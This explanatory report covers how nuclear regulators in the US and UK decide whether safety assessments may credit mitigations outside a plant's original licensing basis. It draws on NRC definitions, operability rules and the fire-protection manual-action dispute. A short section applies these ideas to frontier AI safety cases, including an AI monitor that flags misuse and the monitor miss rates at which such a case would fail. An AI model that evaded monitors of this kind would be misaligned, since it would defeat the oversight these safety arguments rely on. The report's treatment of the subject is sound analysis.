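# Whether Safety Assessments May Count Mitigations Outside the Original Licensing Basis

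## What is a licensing basis, and what does crediting a mitigation mean?

A licensing basis is the set of requirements, analyses and commitments that a regulator relied on when it allowed a facility or product to operate. The term is from nuclear regulation. *Licensing basis*, a reference page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines it as the collection of documents or technical criteria on which the agency bases a licence to build or run a nuclear facility, or to hold and use radioactive material.

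A power reactor runs for decades after a regulator licenses it. In that time engineers install new equipment, hydrologists revise their flood estimates, and parts wear out. Eventually somebody has to assess the plant's safety again, and the result will be better if the assessors can count a pump, procedure or piece of software that nobody considered when the regulator granted the licence. Whether they may count it is partly an engineering question and partly a legal one. Nuclear regulators have worked this question out most fully, but other industries have their own versions. Developers of artificial intelligence, who hold no licence, face a similar question whenever they add a filter or a monitor to a model already in use.

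### Mitigation and credit

A mitigation is any equipment, procedure, software or restriction that makes harm less likely or less severe. Crediting a mitigation means assuming in a safety assessment that it will work, so that the conclusion depends on it. For example, a ceiling sprinkler is a mitigation even if nobody documents it, but it is credited only if the fire engineer's conclusion would not hold without it.

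An invented example shows how much crediting a mitigation can matter. A flood that disables a plant's main cooling pumps occurs, on average, once in 1,000 years. The plant has a backup pump, which fails one time in ten. If the flood occurs and the backup fails, the plant releases radioactive material. The regulator's limit is one such release in 5,000 years.

- Without credit for the backup, every flood leads to a release: 1/1,000 per year, or once in 1,000 years. The plant exceeds the limit by a factor of five.
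- With credit, a release needs the flood and a failed backup: 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per year, or once in 10,000 years. The plant passes with a factor of two to spare.

The hardware, including the pump in the shed, is the same in both calculations. The only difference is whether the analyst counted the pump.

The amount of credit can also vary. The plant would still just meet the limit if the backup failed one time in five, so a cautious analyst with few test records could assume twice the observed failure rate and reach the same conclusion. If the backup failed one time in four, there would be a release every 4,000 years and the plant would not meet the limit.

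The multiplication also assumes that the flood does not affect the backup. Suppose 15 per cent of floods also reach the shed and disable the pump. The chance that the backup is unavailable when the plant needs it is then 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.10), or 23.5 per cent, and the plant releases material about once in 4,300 years. That is over the limit, even though the pump's test record has not changed. A probabilistic risk assessment, the model nuclear engineers use for this purpose, repeats this calculation for a very large number of initiating events and failures, and analysts have to defend an assumption of this kind for each mitigation they credit.

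When the regulator licensed the invented plant, everyone believed that the flood came once in 10,000 years. The plant met the limit with no backup, and the licence papers do not mention one. Years later, hydrologists revise the figure to once in 1,000 years, which makes the plant's calculated risk ten times higher. The operator has since bought a portable pump for some other reason, and wants to count it because doing so would bring the calculated risk back to exactly the once-in-10,000-years figure on which the regulator granted the licence. Most real disputes on this subject are roughly like this one.

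### Does it work, may it count, and who approves?

People in those disputes tend to conflate three questions: whether the mitigation works, whether this assessment may count it, and who must approve counting it. An engineer who cites a pump's perfect test record is answering only the first. A regulator might reply that the pump does not appear in the plant's safety analysis report, the document in which a nuclear licensee describes its plant and the analyses showing that it is safe. The engineer and the regulator can both be right, because they are addressing different questions.

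The NRC explicitly distinguishes between whether equipment works and whether it counts, so the same pump in the same physical condition may count in one calculation and not in another. The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a manual chapter for inspectors, covers how to decide whether equipment can still perform the safety function specified in the licence. Plants also use a looser concept, availability in the risk model, to calculate how long they may take to repair equipment. Under the manual, equipment can be available for the risk model but inoperable under the technical specifications, the part of the licence that lists which equipment must be in working order and within what limits.

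Some analyses exclude whole classes of equipment. US applicants must estimate the radiation dose from an accident that releases a large quantity of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms. According to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, analysts making this estimate "credit only safety-related features". Safety-related equipment is subject to the strictest quality controls and is specially tested for the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. The estimate excludes a commercial pump outside that class, even if the pump has a record of starting reliably.

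A reasonable argument for such strictness is that every piece of ordinary equipment included in a calculation brings a failure rate guessed from thin data, while leaving that equipment out provides a margin for whatever the analysts forgot. The opposing argument is that leaving out working equipment misstates the risk and may direct money and attention to the wrong part of the plant. The NRC's current leadership leans towards the second view. In announcing the 2026 proposal, NRC (2026) quoted its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the rule "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The proposal would still keep the dose analysis as it is. It would loosen requirements through a new formal category of "beyond design basis events", rarer accidents for which the agency thinks plants need not rely solely on safety-related equipment and conservative analysis.

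Either the operator or the regulator might have the authority to approve a change. In the United States, the operator first evaluates a proposed change against the safety analysis report to determine whether it may go ahead alone or must apply to the NRC for a licence amendment, and it keeps a written record of its reasons. This is called change screening. Even if a mitigation works and belongs to a class of equipment that the analysis may count, the operator may still have to wait for the regulator's approval.

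### The current licensing basis, element by element

The US definition is in section 54.3 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 54.3). The NRC adopted it in 1995 as part of the rules for renewing reactor licences. An applicant for renewal has to show that the plant will still meet its current licensing basis as it ages over the extra years, so everybody needs to know what that basis contains.

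According to the eCFR's *§ 54.3 Definitions*, a plant's current licensing basis consists mainly of the NRC requirements that apply to that plant and the licensee's written commitments for complying with those requirements and staying within the plant's design basis. The commitments must be "docketed and in effect". Docketed documents are on the NRC's official record for that plant.

The requirements consist of regulations from sixteen parts of title 10 and their appendices, orders that the NRC addresses directly to licensees, conditions that it writes into the licence, technical specifications, and exemptions, which permit a licensee not to follow a rule. Because orders, conditions and exemptions differ from plant to plant, two reactors of the same design can have different licensing bases.

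The definition also includes the plant-specific design-basis information in the most recent final safety analysis report. "Final" distinguishes this report, which supports an operating licence, from the preliminary one that supports a construction permit. The operator must keep updating the final report for as long as the plant runs.

Commitments are the least tidy part of the licensing basis because they come from several kinds of documents. An operator makes them in correspondence with the NRC, for instance in response to an enforcement action, a bulletin or a generic letter. Bulletins and generic letters are notices that the NRC sends to many plants about a shared problem. The definition also covers commitments in the NRC's own safety evaluations and in the event reports that operators file after something goes wrong. A commitment counts as long as it remains in effect.

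If the operator of the invented plant buys the portable pump and tells nobody, the pump is outside the current licensing basis. If the operator answers an NRC bulletin with a letter promising to keep the pump fuelled and test it every three months, then under the wording of section 54.3 that promise is inside the basis once the letter is on the docket. This requires no licence amendment, and the NRC may not have checked the one-in-ten failure rate. The promise covers only keeping and testing the pump, so it does not by itself allow the flood analysis to take credit for the pump.

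### The design basis

The design basis is narrower than the licensing basis, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Section 50.2 of the same title defines the design basis as the information that identifies the specific functions a piece of equipment must perform and the specific values or ranges that engineers chose as reference bounds for its design. NRC repeats this definition for its inspectors. Engineers may take the values from accepted good practice or derive them, by calculation or experiment, from the effects of a postulated accident.

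To take an invented example, a design basis might require the emergency pump to deliver 200 litres of water a second within 30 seconds of a pipe break. Delivering cooling water is the function, and the two numbers are its bounds. Facts about the plant such as the pump's brand or the colour of the shed are not part of the design basis.

Operators and regulators first settle the licensing basis during the original licensing of the plant. The inspection manual describes the design basis of safety-related equipment as the subset of the current licensing basis that deals mainly with preventing and mitigating accidents. The rest covers matters such as training, security and environmental protection. The manual treats only some of the functions described in the licensing basis as necessary for equipment to be judged operable, so including a function in the basis does not settle every question about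 whether an assessment may count it.

In practice, the boundary of the design basis has been hard to find. In a draft regulatory guide, *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases*, NRC staff conceded that they had not applied the definition consistently and that safety analysis reports varied widely in how much information they contained. Their engineering inspections in the mid-1980s had also found that some operators had not adequately maintained their design-basis information. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote its own guidance, which the NRC endorsed; the revised text appears in NEI's *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000). Checking whether a given pump is in a plant's licensing basis is therefore not always simple, and at an older plant it may take substantial archival work.

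The 2026 proposal would not change this definition, because the NRC found the existing wording flexible enough. The proposal would instead define "design basis events", the events against which engineers test safety-related equipment. The regulations have long used that term to identify such equipment without giving it a general definition. The proposed amendments to the renewal rules would also leave section 54.3 unchanged. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 31 August 2026 as the end of the comment period and 26 February 2027 as the NRC's planned publication date for the final rule.

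### Why "original" and "current" come apart

The NRC's short reference definition covers the licensing basis at the time the agency issues a licence, while Section 54.3 covers the current one, including all modifications and additions to the operator's commitments "over the life of the license". The section refers to the most recent safety analysis report and does not define an "original" licensing basis.

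The two come to differ in several ways. The NRC may approve an amendment that an operator applied for, issue an order, or grant an exemption, and an operator may make a promise in a letter. Sometimes the NRC also writes a new regulation for an accident outside those it first used to define the design basis. It discusses two examples in the 2026 proposal. One is station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power, from both the grid and its own emergency supply. The other is an "anticipated transient without scram", in which the reactor should shut down automatically (a scram) but fails to. After studies of plant risk and some operating experience, the agency imposed requirements for both. Plants had to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover.

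At a plant licensed before the blackout rule, a mitigation for blackout was outside the original licensing basis because the original analysts had not considered the event. The measure became part of the current basis once the rule applied and the operator had documented how the plant would comply. It would make little sense to exclude it from a blackout assessment decades later because it was not in the original basis.

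Mitigations outside the original licensing basis vary widely in regulatory status. Some went through a full regulatory review later. Others are in the current basis only because an operator made a commitment in a letter, and some are equipment that the operator bought and never disclosed. For US nuclear plants, the useful distinction is whether a mitigation is in the *current* basis. Its absence from the original basis is not in itself a reason to exclude it, though it may be a reason to check for an amendment that added it.

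This drift may increase. The 2026 proposal would allow the NRC to renew a licence for up to 40 years at a time. A plant near the end of such a term could be operating under a licensing basis that shares little with the original.

### Two other American lists

Other official descriptions of the current licensing basis differ slightly from the one in section 54.3. NRC Inspection Manual Chapter 0326 defines the term as a set of NRC requirements and lists regulations, orders, licence conditions, exemptions, technical specifications and design-basis information. The list omits the operator's written commitments, which take up a good part of section 54.3.

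The manual's omission of commitments probably seldom matters. Its list opens with "include but are not limited to", so it does not strictly exclude them. The main definition also mentions only requirements, and a voluntary promise is not naturally a requirement, but a few pages later the manual includes "requirements or commitments" from the current licensing basis among the things that an operability decision may take into account. A manual for inspectors cannot amend a regulation in any case, and section 54.3 defines the term only for licence renewal. The omission would matter for a mitigation that is in the basis only because of a letter, like the portable pump that the operator promised to keep fuelled. The regulation's list covers that promise, but under the manual's list the operator would have to argue that it belongs in the basis.

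The newest description of a licensing basis is in 10 CFR Part 53, which the NRC presents as the first new reactor licensing framework in decades. The final rule appeared on 30 March 2026 and offers applicants a route to a licence that depends less on the technology of today's large water-cooled reactors. Part 53 uses the term "licensing-basis information". eCFR's *General Provisions* defines this as the information in the regulations, orders, licences, certifications or approvals that the NRC issues for a plant licensed under Part 53, plus the information that an applicant or licensee submits in a safety analysis report, program description or other licensing-related document that Part 53 requires.

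| | 10 CFR 54.3 | Manual Chapter 0326 | 10 CFR Part 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Current licensing basis | Current licensing basis | Licensing-basis information |
| Regulations and orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence conditions and technical specifications | Yes | Yes | Yes, as contents of the licence |
| Exemptions | Yes | Yes | Not by name; probably as approvals |
| From the safety analysis report | Design-basis information | Design-basis information | All the information submitted in it |
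| Commitments in letters | Yes, if docketed and in effect | Not on the list | Only in a document that Part 53 requires |

The new definition covers everything the operator submitted in the safety analysis report, whereas section 54.3 covers only the design-basis information. It may be narrower in another respect, because it seems to exclude a promise in a letter that no rule required. Both definitions will remain in use, since plants licensed under the older rules keep the older definition and the list of regulations in section 54.3 does not include Part 53.

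Part 53 is also unusually clear about which equipment an analysis may credit. For most accident sequences an applicant must study, from those expected during the plant's life to the very rare, the definitions account for the expected response of all the plant's equipment "regardless of safety classification". For design-basis accidents, which set the design requirements for safety-related equipment, the analysis relies only on that equipment. A commercial-grade backup pump could therefore count in the first kind of analysis but not the second.

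The class of a piece of equipment depends on what the safety argument needs it for. Equipment is safety-related if the applicant relies on it to meet the main safety criteria. If the applicant relies on it only for a significant reduction in risk, or as an additional layer of defence, it falls into a middle class. Equipment in both classes must receive what the rule calls special treatment, meaning quality assurance and other controls beyond ordinary commercial practice, so that it performs "with the reliability assumed in the analysis". An operator who credits a pump in an assessment with a one-in-ten failure rate should therefore expect to have to keep it that reliable.

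The arithmetic would not be enough by itself either. Part 53 defines defence in depth as two or more independent layers of protection, arranged so that the plant never depends exclusively on one of them, "no matter how robust". In the invented plant, only the backup pump prevents a flood from causing a release. The plant meets the limit of once in 5,000 years, but its operator would still have to explain why it relies on the pump alone.

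### The British arrangement

A British nuclear site also needs a licence, under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, but the licence works differently. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches a standard set of conditions to it, listed by title in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Several of these conditions require the operator to produce and maintain a safety case.

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives this definition and lists four components: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. The system is presumed unsafe until somebody makes a convincing argument that it is safe. A safety analysis report may contain much of the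 same material, since it also sets out analyses to show that a plant is safe. In a safety case, however, the author must explain why the evidence is enough, and proof that the designers followed the rules is not sufficient.

Condition 23 is the central one. According to ONR, it requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Under condition 14 the operator must have arrangements for producing safety cases, and under condition 15 it must review and reassess them periodically. Further conditions require "adequate documentation to justify safety" when the operator builds a facility, commissions it, modifies it or takes it out of service. ONR can choose to approve the operator's arrangements and can call for copies of the documents.

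An American engineer first asks whether the portable pump is in the documents that make up the current licensing basis. If the operator of the invented plant were British, it would revise the safety case to include the pump. The argument would then be about whether the revised case is adequate, which depends on how good the evidence for the one-in-ten failure rate is and whether a flood could reach the shed. The age of the mitigation has little bearing on either question. The British approach seems to make it easier to bring a new measure into the assessment, though not necessarily to win credit for it, and a modification to the plant still needs its own documentation.

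Crediting a mitigation creates obligations here as well. The operator must derive limits and conditions for running the plant, and ONR tells its inspectors to examine how these reflect the assumptions and requirements of the safety case. If the case assumes a working pump, there should be a rule about maintaining it.

Such a system depends on someone being able to tell an adequate argument from an inadequate one. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety, although practitioners mostly believe in them. A list of docketed documents is cruder, but two people can check it and get the same answer, at least when the records are in order.

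### The terms for artificial intelligence

Applying these ideas to AI requires three more terms. A frontier model, or frontier AI system, is a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of its day. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that states which mitigations each dangerous capability requires. It applies to all of the developer's frontier systems, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. A deployment-time mitigation is a measure that the developer applies around a model in use, such as filtering what users may ask, monitoring what they do with the answers, or limiting who gets access.

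No regulator has licensed these AI models in the way that the NRC licenses a reactor, so they have no licensing basis in the NRC's sense for a filter to fall outside. It is an open question which documents, if any, serve as an equivalent. The concept of crediting a mitigation, however, applies directly to AI models. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use, where an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a staff member. The objective, similar to one a nuclear power station might use, is to keep the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million.

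In their sketch, they argue that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. The system description includes the monitoring assistant, but the main conclusion does not depend on it, so in the nuclear sense it has no credit. For models with much more dangerous capabilities, they suggest, a developer could instead argue that its safeguards are effective. Such a case might fail if the monitor missed one attack in four and pass if it missed one in ten, so the developer would need evidence for the miss rate.

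## Can an unlicensed measure keep a faulty nuclear plant running?

A nuclear plant can use a measure outside its licensing basis to keep running, but only if the measure meets certain conditions, and only until the operator repairs the faulty equipment. When equipment required by the technical specifications becomes inoperable, meaning it can't perform its specified safety function, the specifications typically give the operator a fixed time to restore it while the reactor runs. After that, the plant may have to shut down. An operator with a weak pump would rather show that the pump is still operable, perhaps with the help of an extra fan or a newer calculation.

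The decision is called an operability determination. The NRC's guidance on it is Inspection Manual Chapter 0326. The current edition took effect on 1 October 2019 and still appears in the manual's contents list of 28 August 2026 (NRC, 2026). Where the chapter differs from a plant's technical specifications, the specifications govern.

An earlier edition, NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015), listed an operator's docketed written commitments as part of the current licensing basis. The present list lacks them because the NRC removed them sometime between 2015 and 2019, not because the original drafters overlooked them.

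### From a fault to a decision

Once a senior reactor operator, the licensed supervisor on shift, has declared equipment such as a pump operable, plant staff may assume it stays operable until they have evidence to the contrary. NRC calls this the presumption of operability. Periodic tests, known as surveillances, support the presumption.

A fault ends the presumption only if it has more than a trivial effect on what the equipment can do, or would have one during an accident in which the plant needed that equipment. A question or a worry is not enough. Suppose a test of an emergency diesel generator shows a warm bearing, and the shift supervisor judges that the heat does not matter. An inspector who disagrees should bring credible technical evidence that the supervisor did not consider, such as a rising trend over earlier tests or a temperature limit in the manufacturer's manual that is lower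 than the alarm setting.

Equipment that loses the presumption of operability is not automatically inoperable. The operator must now give positive reasons for believing that it works, and this is the operability determination proper. Engineers identify the affected equipment and anything similar that might have the same fault. They work out which safety functions the equipment performs, what the licensing basis requires of it, and how the fault affects it. Their evidence can be a calculation, a full or partial test, operating experience, engineering judgement or a mixture of these. The shift supervisor then makes the decision, even if someone else wrote the analysis. If the equipment has no power or has failed its surveillance, the supervisor must declare it inoperable without further analysis.

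The standard is "reasonable assurance", which NRC explains as a high degree of confidence, short of certainty, with no number attached. A pump that has become more likely to fail can still pass, as long as the increase does not erode that confidence. The 2015 edition used the phrase "reasonable expectation" and also asked for a high degree of confidence, so the new name has probably changed little. Both editions classify equipment as either operable or inoperable, with no category in between. A supervisor who learns something that undermines an earlier decision that equipment is operable should declare it inoperable at that point.

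Lochbaum (2013) gives an example in *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)*, written when he worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC. A plant discovers that it missed a test of some safety equipment, due every six months, and it cannot run the test while the reactor is operating. If the equipment has always passed by a wide margin and nothing suggests that it would now fail, the plant has a justification for continuing to operate.

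Plants sometimes get these decisions wrong. Lochbaum reports that NRC inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found that the operator's conclusion about one reactor was mistaken and that the same problem affected the other two. Inspectors review only a sample of these decisions. For a site with one reactor, NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2019), a routine inspection procedure, allots 87 to 113 hours a year for 15 to 21 reviews, or between five and six hours each.

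### Why the accident has to be assumed

An operability determination assumes that the accident happens. Suppose a cracked support would let a pump fall over in a severe earthquake, such earthquakes occur once in 10,000 years, and the repair will take two weeks. The chance of such an earthquake during the repair is about 1 in 260,000, but the operator may not use that figure to call the pump operable.

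The NRC derives this rule from the definition of the word. Equipment has to perform its safety function only if the accident occurs, so the accident's frequency is irrelevant. In practice, an argument from low probability would also excuse almost any broken equipment, because the accidents that a plant's safety equipment exists for are all rare and two weeks is a short time. The probability still helps determine how quickly the plant should reach a decision and make the repair.

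The assumption also means that equipment must work in the conditions the accident would create. Lochbaum gives the example of an impaired cooling system for a diesel generator room. Workers test it in January, with the generator off and an outside temperature of 18°F (about −8°C), and the room stays a degree or two below the permitted maximum. That result probably would not show that the system could cool the room on a hot day with the generator running.

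Analysts also may not credit equipment that the accident itself would destroy. If a broken pipe would whip round and smash a pump, they cannot count that pump as a defence against the break. The same problem arises when a flood reaches the shed where the backup pump is kept, but in this analysis there is no failure rate to adjust. If a fault means that the accident would disable the equipment and the plant would lose a specified safety function, the equipment is inoperable.

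### Interim measures and borrowed methods

A compensatory measure is an interim action that makes up for degraded equipment until the operator repairs it. It can preserve or improve the capability of equipment that is still operable, or let staff monitor a deteriorating part and act before it fails. It can also restore inoperable equipment to operable status. This use matters most for the question of credit, because the plant's compliance then depends on the measure. The chapter does not require the measure to come from the licensing basis. In principle it could involve FLEX equipment, the portable pumps and generators that US plants acquired after the Fukushima accident.

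The NRC generally expects compensatory measures to be relatively simple, to have little effect on operators, and to be documented. Its stated concern is that degraded equipment can place an extra burden on operators. They will already be busy in an accident, and a complicated measure would give them more chances to make mistakes. Documentation allows someone who was not there to check the reasoning. The measure has to be temporary because a permanent one would amount to a redesign of the plant, which would have to go through the normal change process. Even a temporary measure needs its own change screening if it alters the plant or its procedures.

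The NRC has its inspectors check that the measure is in place and works as intended, and that it does not make the system run in a way that conflicts with the system's safety function. They also consider whether other faults at the plant could make the measure fail. For example, a portable fan is a poor remedy if the only socket for it is on a circuit that is out for maintenance.

A newer calculation can also help. An operator normally needs NRC approval before departing from a method of analysis described in the safety analysis report. Operability determinations are exempt while the repair is pending, so engineers may use a different method or computer code. The exemption makes sense because the original designers may never have calculated what happens to a pipe with one support missing. The ordinary rule applies again if the final repair relies on the new method.

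NRC sets several conditions on these methods:

- If a regulation or licence condition names the method for a particular purpose, the plant still has to comply with it.
- The method must suit the equipment, the plant and the fault, and must model the effect of the fault. Approval at a similar plant is not sufficient justification on its own.
- The results must be in the same terms as the acceptance criteria in the licensing basis. If the limit is in one measure of radiation dose, a result in a different measure does not show compliance.
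- Engineers may use "best estimate" codes, which aim for a realistic answer where older methods often aimed for a pessimistic one. They should benchmark the results against the licensing-basis method to make sure that the new code does not overstate what the equipment can do.
- The software must be under the plant's quality assurance programme, with qualified people available to check the results.

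Engineers developed seismic margin assessment, for example, to find out how much stronger a plant is than its design earthquake requires, so the method goes beyond the design basis. The NRC lets engineers use it to show that equipment is operable until the plant again complies with its licensing basis, provided that they use the newer ground motion estimates from the post-Fukushima reviews.

If a flaw in the most important class of pressure-retaining parts meets neither the engineering code's acceptance standards nor any alternative the NRC has accepted, the operator should declare the part inoperable. The NRC regards the code as the minimum for these parts because their safety function is so important.

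### When a person replaces an automatic system

The strictest limit on compensatory measures applies to the automatic devices that protect safety limits, which are bounds on important reactor variables. A plant operator may not call such a device operable on the ground that staff will do its job by hand, because the regulations require these devices to be set so that automatic action corrects the problem before the reactor passes the limit. Manual action does not meet this requirement, even if it is fast and follows written instructions. Staff may still act by hand to make the plant safe, but the plant operator may not count this when determining whether the device is operable.

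A person may temporarily stand in for an automatic system that does not protect a safety limit, if the operator can show that the person would succeed. In another invented case, the cooling fan in a diesel generator room should start by itself when the room gets hot, but its thermostat has failed. Without the fan, the generator's controls would overheat 40 minutes after the generator starts. A new thermostat will arrive next week, and until then the operator proposes to have a worker walk over and switch the fan on at a local panel. The fan does not protect a safety limit, so the proposal may go forward. The operator then has to consider the matters that NRC lists, which apply to this case as follows.

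- *Signal.* Somebody has to know that the fan is needed, and the broken thermostat will not tell them. The simplest answer is to send the worker whenever the generator starts.
- *Time.* Dispatching the worker takes three minutes, the walk six, and unlocking the panel and starting the fan four. That is 13 minutes out of the 40 available.
- *Access and hazards.* The route has to be passable in the accident, with its heat, noise, radiation and poor light. The worker needs the key to the panel.
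- *Staffing.* The worker must be on site on every shift and free to go. Somebody who is also in the fire brigade may be unavailable.
- *Procedures and training.* The existing emergency procedures assume that the fan starts itself. The plant needs a written instruction, and the workers need training on it, before anyone takes credit for the action.
- *Quirks of the equipment.* If the fan resets itself after a dip in voltage, the worker may have to stay beside it.

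The plan looks sound for a simple loss of outside power, but the generator may also have to run after a steam pipe breaks. In this plant, the steam would fill the corridor on the worker's route. A detour adds 20 minutes, bringing the total to 33 and leaving a margin of seven. The chapter sets no minimum margin, so whether seven minutes gives reasonable assurance is a matter of judgement, and an inspector would have good grounds to question it. NRC approval of the same manual action for the same function at a similar plant may be reasonable evidence in its favour. Either way, the arrangement must end promptly once the thermostat is repaired.

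### How manual actions replaced fire barriers

At a number of American plants, manual actions did not end promptly. The dispute that followed goes back to March 1975, when a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety equipment and of its backups together, because they ran too close to each other. In 1980 the NRC adopted a rule, paragraph III.G.2 of Appendix R to its reactor regulations, for plants licensed before 1979. Where the cables or equipment of two redundant shutdown systems share a fire area, the plant must keep one of the systems free of fire damage in one of three ways:

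- a barrier that resists fire for three hours;
- more than 20 feet (about six metres) of separation with nothing combustible in between, together with fire detectors and automatic suppression such as sprinklers;
- a barrier that resists fire for one hour, again with detectors and automatic suppression.

These plants already existed, so some could not easily comply. The NRC granted many exemptions to 60 licensees where it judged that another method was good enough.

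Many plants built their fire barriers from Thermo-Lag, a material that turned out in the early 1990s not to resist fire for the required time. The NRC eventually required plants to replace it. *Regulatory Expectations with Appendix R Paragraph III.G.2 Operator Manual Actions* (NRC, 2006) reports that the agency began systematic inspections of shutdown capability in 2000 and found that many plants had neither upgraded the barriers nor separated the cables. Some relied instead on operator manual actions, in which staff would go through the plant and work valves, switches and circuit breakers by hand if fire destroyed the cables. The NRC had not reviewed these plans, and some plants were treating them as a permanent solution. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2005), an anti-nuclear group, reported more than 100 unapproved manual actions at the Shearon Harris plant alone.

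The operators denied breaking the rule. Some argued that a neighbouring paragraph allowed manual actions, and others argued that III.G.2 did not expressly forbid them. According to *Comments on DG-1136 and Proposed Rule*, a submission to the NRC in the dispute, agency staff had accepted manual actions under that neighbouring paragraph as early as 1983. At a meeting in June 2002, NEI told the NRC that the practice was widespread and had begun before the problems with Thermo-Lag. The NRC continued to treat unapproved actions as violations, but from March 2003 it regarded those that met its interim inspection criteria as having little or no safety significance.

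### The rule that nobody wanted

The agency then tried to change the rule to avoid many exemption requests. NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2005) proposed manual actions as a fourth way to comply, as long as the fire area also had detectors and automatic suppression. While planning the change, the agency had acknowledged that replacing a fire barrier with people's actions can increase risk, though it expected the increase to be minimal for actions that passed its tests.

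Under the proposal, an action would have to be feasible, meaning that staff could do it at all, and reliable, meaning that everyone who might have to do it could do it repeatedly. The operator would have to draw up a timeline from the detection of the fire to a stable shutdown, and identify the instruments, communications and protective gear that staff would need. It would also have to write the actions into procedures, train people on them, and keep enough staff on site at all times. Before relying on an action, the operator would have to demonstrate it with an established crew, and then repeat the demonstration periodically.

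A demonstration cannot reproduce smoke, fear or every possible fire, so the NRC also wanted a time margin. It found no usable data on how large the margin should be, so it convened a panel of experts, who settled on a factor of at least two. If an action typically takes just under 15 minutes, the plant should have 30 minutes available. In the invented plant, the controls overheat after 40 minutes. The worker has enough margin on the short route, which takes 13 minutes (26 when doubled), but not on the detour, which takes 33 (66 when doubled).

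The industry supported having a rule but objected to this one. Marion (2005), writing for NEI in *Comments on NRC Proposed Rule "Fire Protection Program"*, argued that the NRC had already accepted many manual actions in safety evaluations and inspection reports. He said that plants already had suppression wherever their analyses showed a significant fire hazard, and that adding it elsewhere would cost $10 million to $100 million per site and increase the risk of internal flooding. He called the factor of two an unprecedented "100% penalty", since the NRC required no such margin for the manual actions that plants credit in other accidents. He also considered the analyses pessimistic enough already, because they assumed that a fire instantly destroyed every unprotected cable in the area.

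Marion's complaint about consistency has some merit, and the factor of two did rest on opinion. But the pessimistic assumptions he describes concern fire damage to cables. They have little to do with how long a person in breathing apparatus takes to find the right valve, which was a large part of what the margin was for.

Nuclear Information and Resource Service criticized the proposal from the other side. It did not see how the NRC could call manual actions comparable to fire barriers, since a barrier has to pass a standard furnace test and is meant to keep the cables working, while a manual action is for use after the cables have burned. It also objected that the rule would remove the exemption process, which let the public examine and challenge each case. The group pointed out that although improvised manual actions had helped save the reactors at Browns Ferry, the NRC's own review of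 that fire recommended separation, barriers and sprinklers. Its claim that manual actions are largely impossible to inspect seems too strong, given the demonstrations that the proposal required. But preventing damage is different from coping with it, and the NRC's case for treating them as comparable relied heavily on the sprinklers.

The NRC withdrew the rule in March 2006. The withdrawal notice, NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2006), reports about 80 comments from 14 individuals and organisations. Industry commenters had warned that many plants would not meet the suppression requirement or the other criteria, so the NRC would still receive a large number of exemption requests. The notice says the rule was withdrawn because this would defeat its purpose. The agency did not find that manual actions were unsafe, or that they were as good as barriers.

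### What the NRC required instead

In Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-10, issued on 30 June 2006, NRC restated its reading of the 1980 rule. Paragraph III.G.2 lists three ways to protect a shutdown system, and manual action is not one of them. A plant that protected one system in one of these ways could consider manual actions for the other system. Otherwise it needed an exemption or had to switch to an alternative the regulations allowed, such as a separate means of shutdown or NFPA 805, a newer fire standard based on risk.

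Under the summary, inspection reports, meeting minutes and letters from the operator also did not release a plant from the rule, even if they showed that NRC staff had known about a manual action for years. An exemption granted to one plant did not cover another in a similar position. At a plant licensed before 1979, even a formal NRC safety evaluation approving the action did not replace an exemption, although the staff expected to grant one based on the old evaluation without further review. Plants licensed later were not subject to III.G.2, so for them the safety evaluation was enough. An identical manual action, such as turning a valve by hand, could therefore be a violation at one plant and acceptable at another, depending on when the NRC had licensed them.

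Operators had six months from the withdrawal notice to begin corrective action and three years to finish it, though plants that had committed to NFPA 805 could have longer. In the meantime, a manual action could serve as a compensatory measure if it met the 2003 inspection criteria, but the agency would not accept it as a permanent arrangement.

The proposed rule never took effect, but its tests of feasibility and reliability are the basis of NUREG-1852, a reference report the NRC published in 2007 for staff who review manual actions in exemption requests. The report is guidance, so it is not binding as the rule would have been.

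Full compliance took much longer than three years. Lochbaum (2013), in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, cited a government audit report that listed 47 reactors still moving to NFPA 805, and inferred that they met neither the old fire rule nor the new one. He complained that the NRC formally analyses costs and benefits before it imposes a requirement, but not before it tolerates a breach of one. His evidence included a request from Duke, a plant operator, for two more years to comply with NFPA 805, but in that case the NRC did analyse the risk, and it refused the request. It put the increase in core damage frequency at about four times its limit for a plant with very low total risk, and 40 times its limit for a plant with high total risk.

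## Can a risk estimate count equipment outside the licensing basis?

A probabilistic risk assessment can count equipment that the design-basis analysis leaves out, and American plants and the NRC both build models that do so. They have argued about how much credit to give this equipment and which decisions the resulting numbers can support. In an operability determination, a plant may not argue that the accident is unlikely. But a risk assessment is made up of likelihoods, so it can count even a pump that fails one time in three.

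### The plant as it is

A design-basis analysis relies only on qualified equipment. In a risk assessment, analysts estimate how often the reactor core would actually be damaged, so they count a commercial pump if staff would fetch it.

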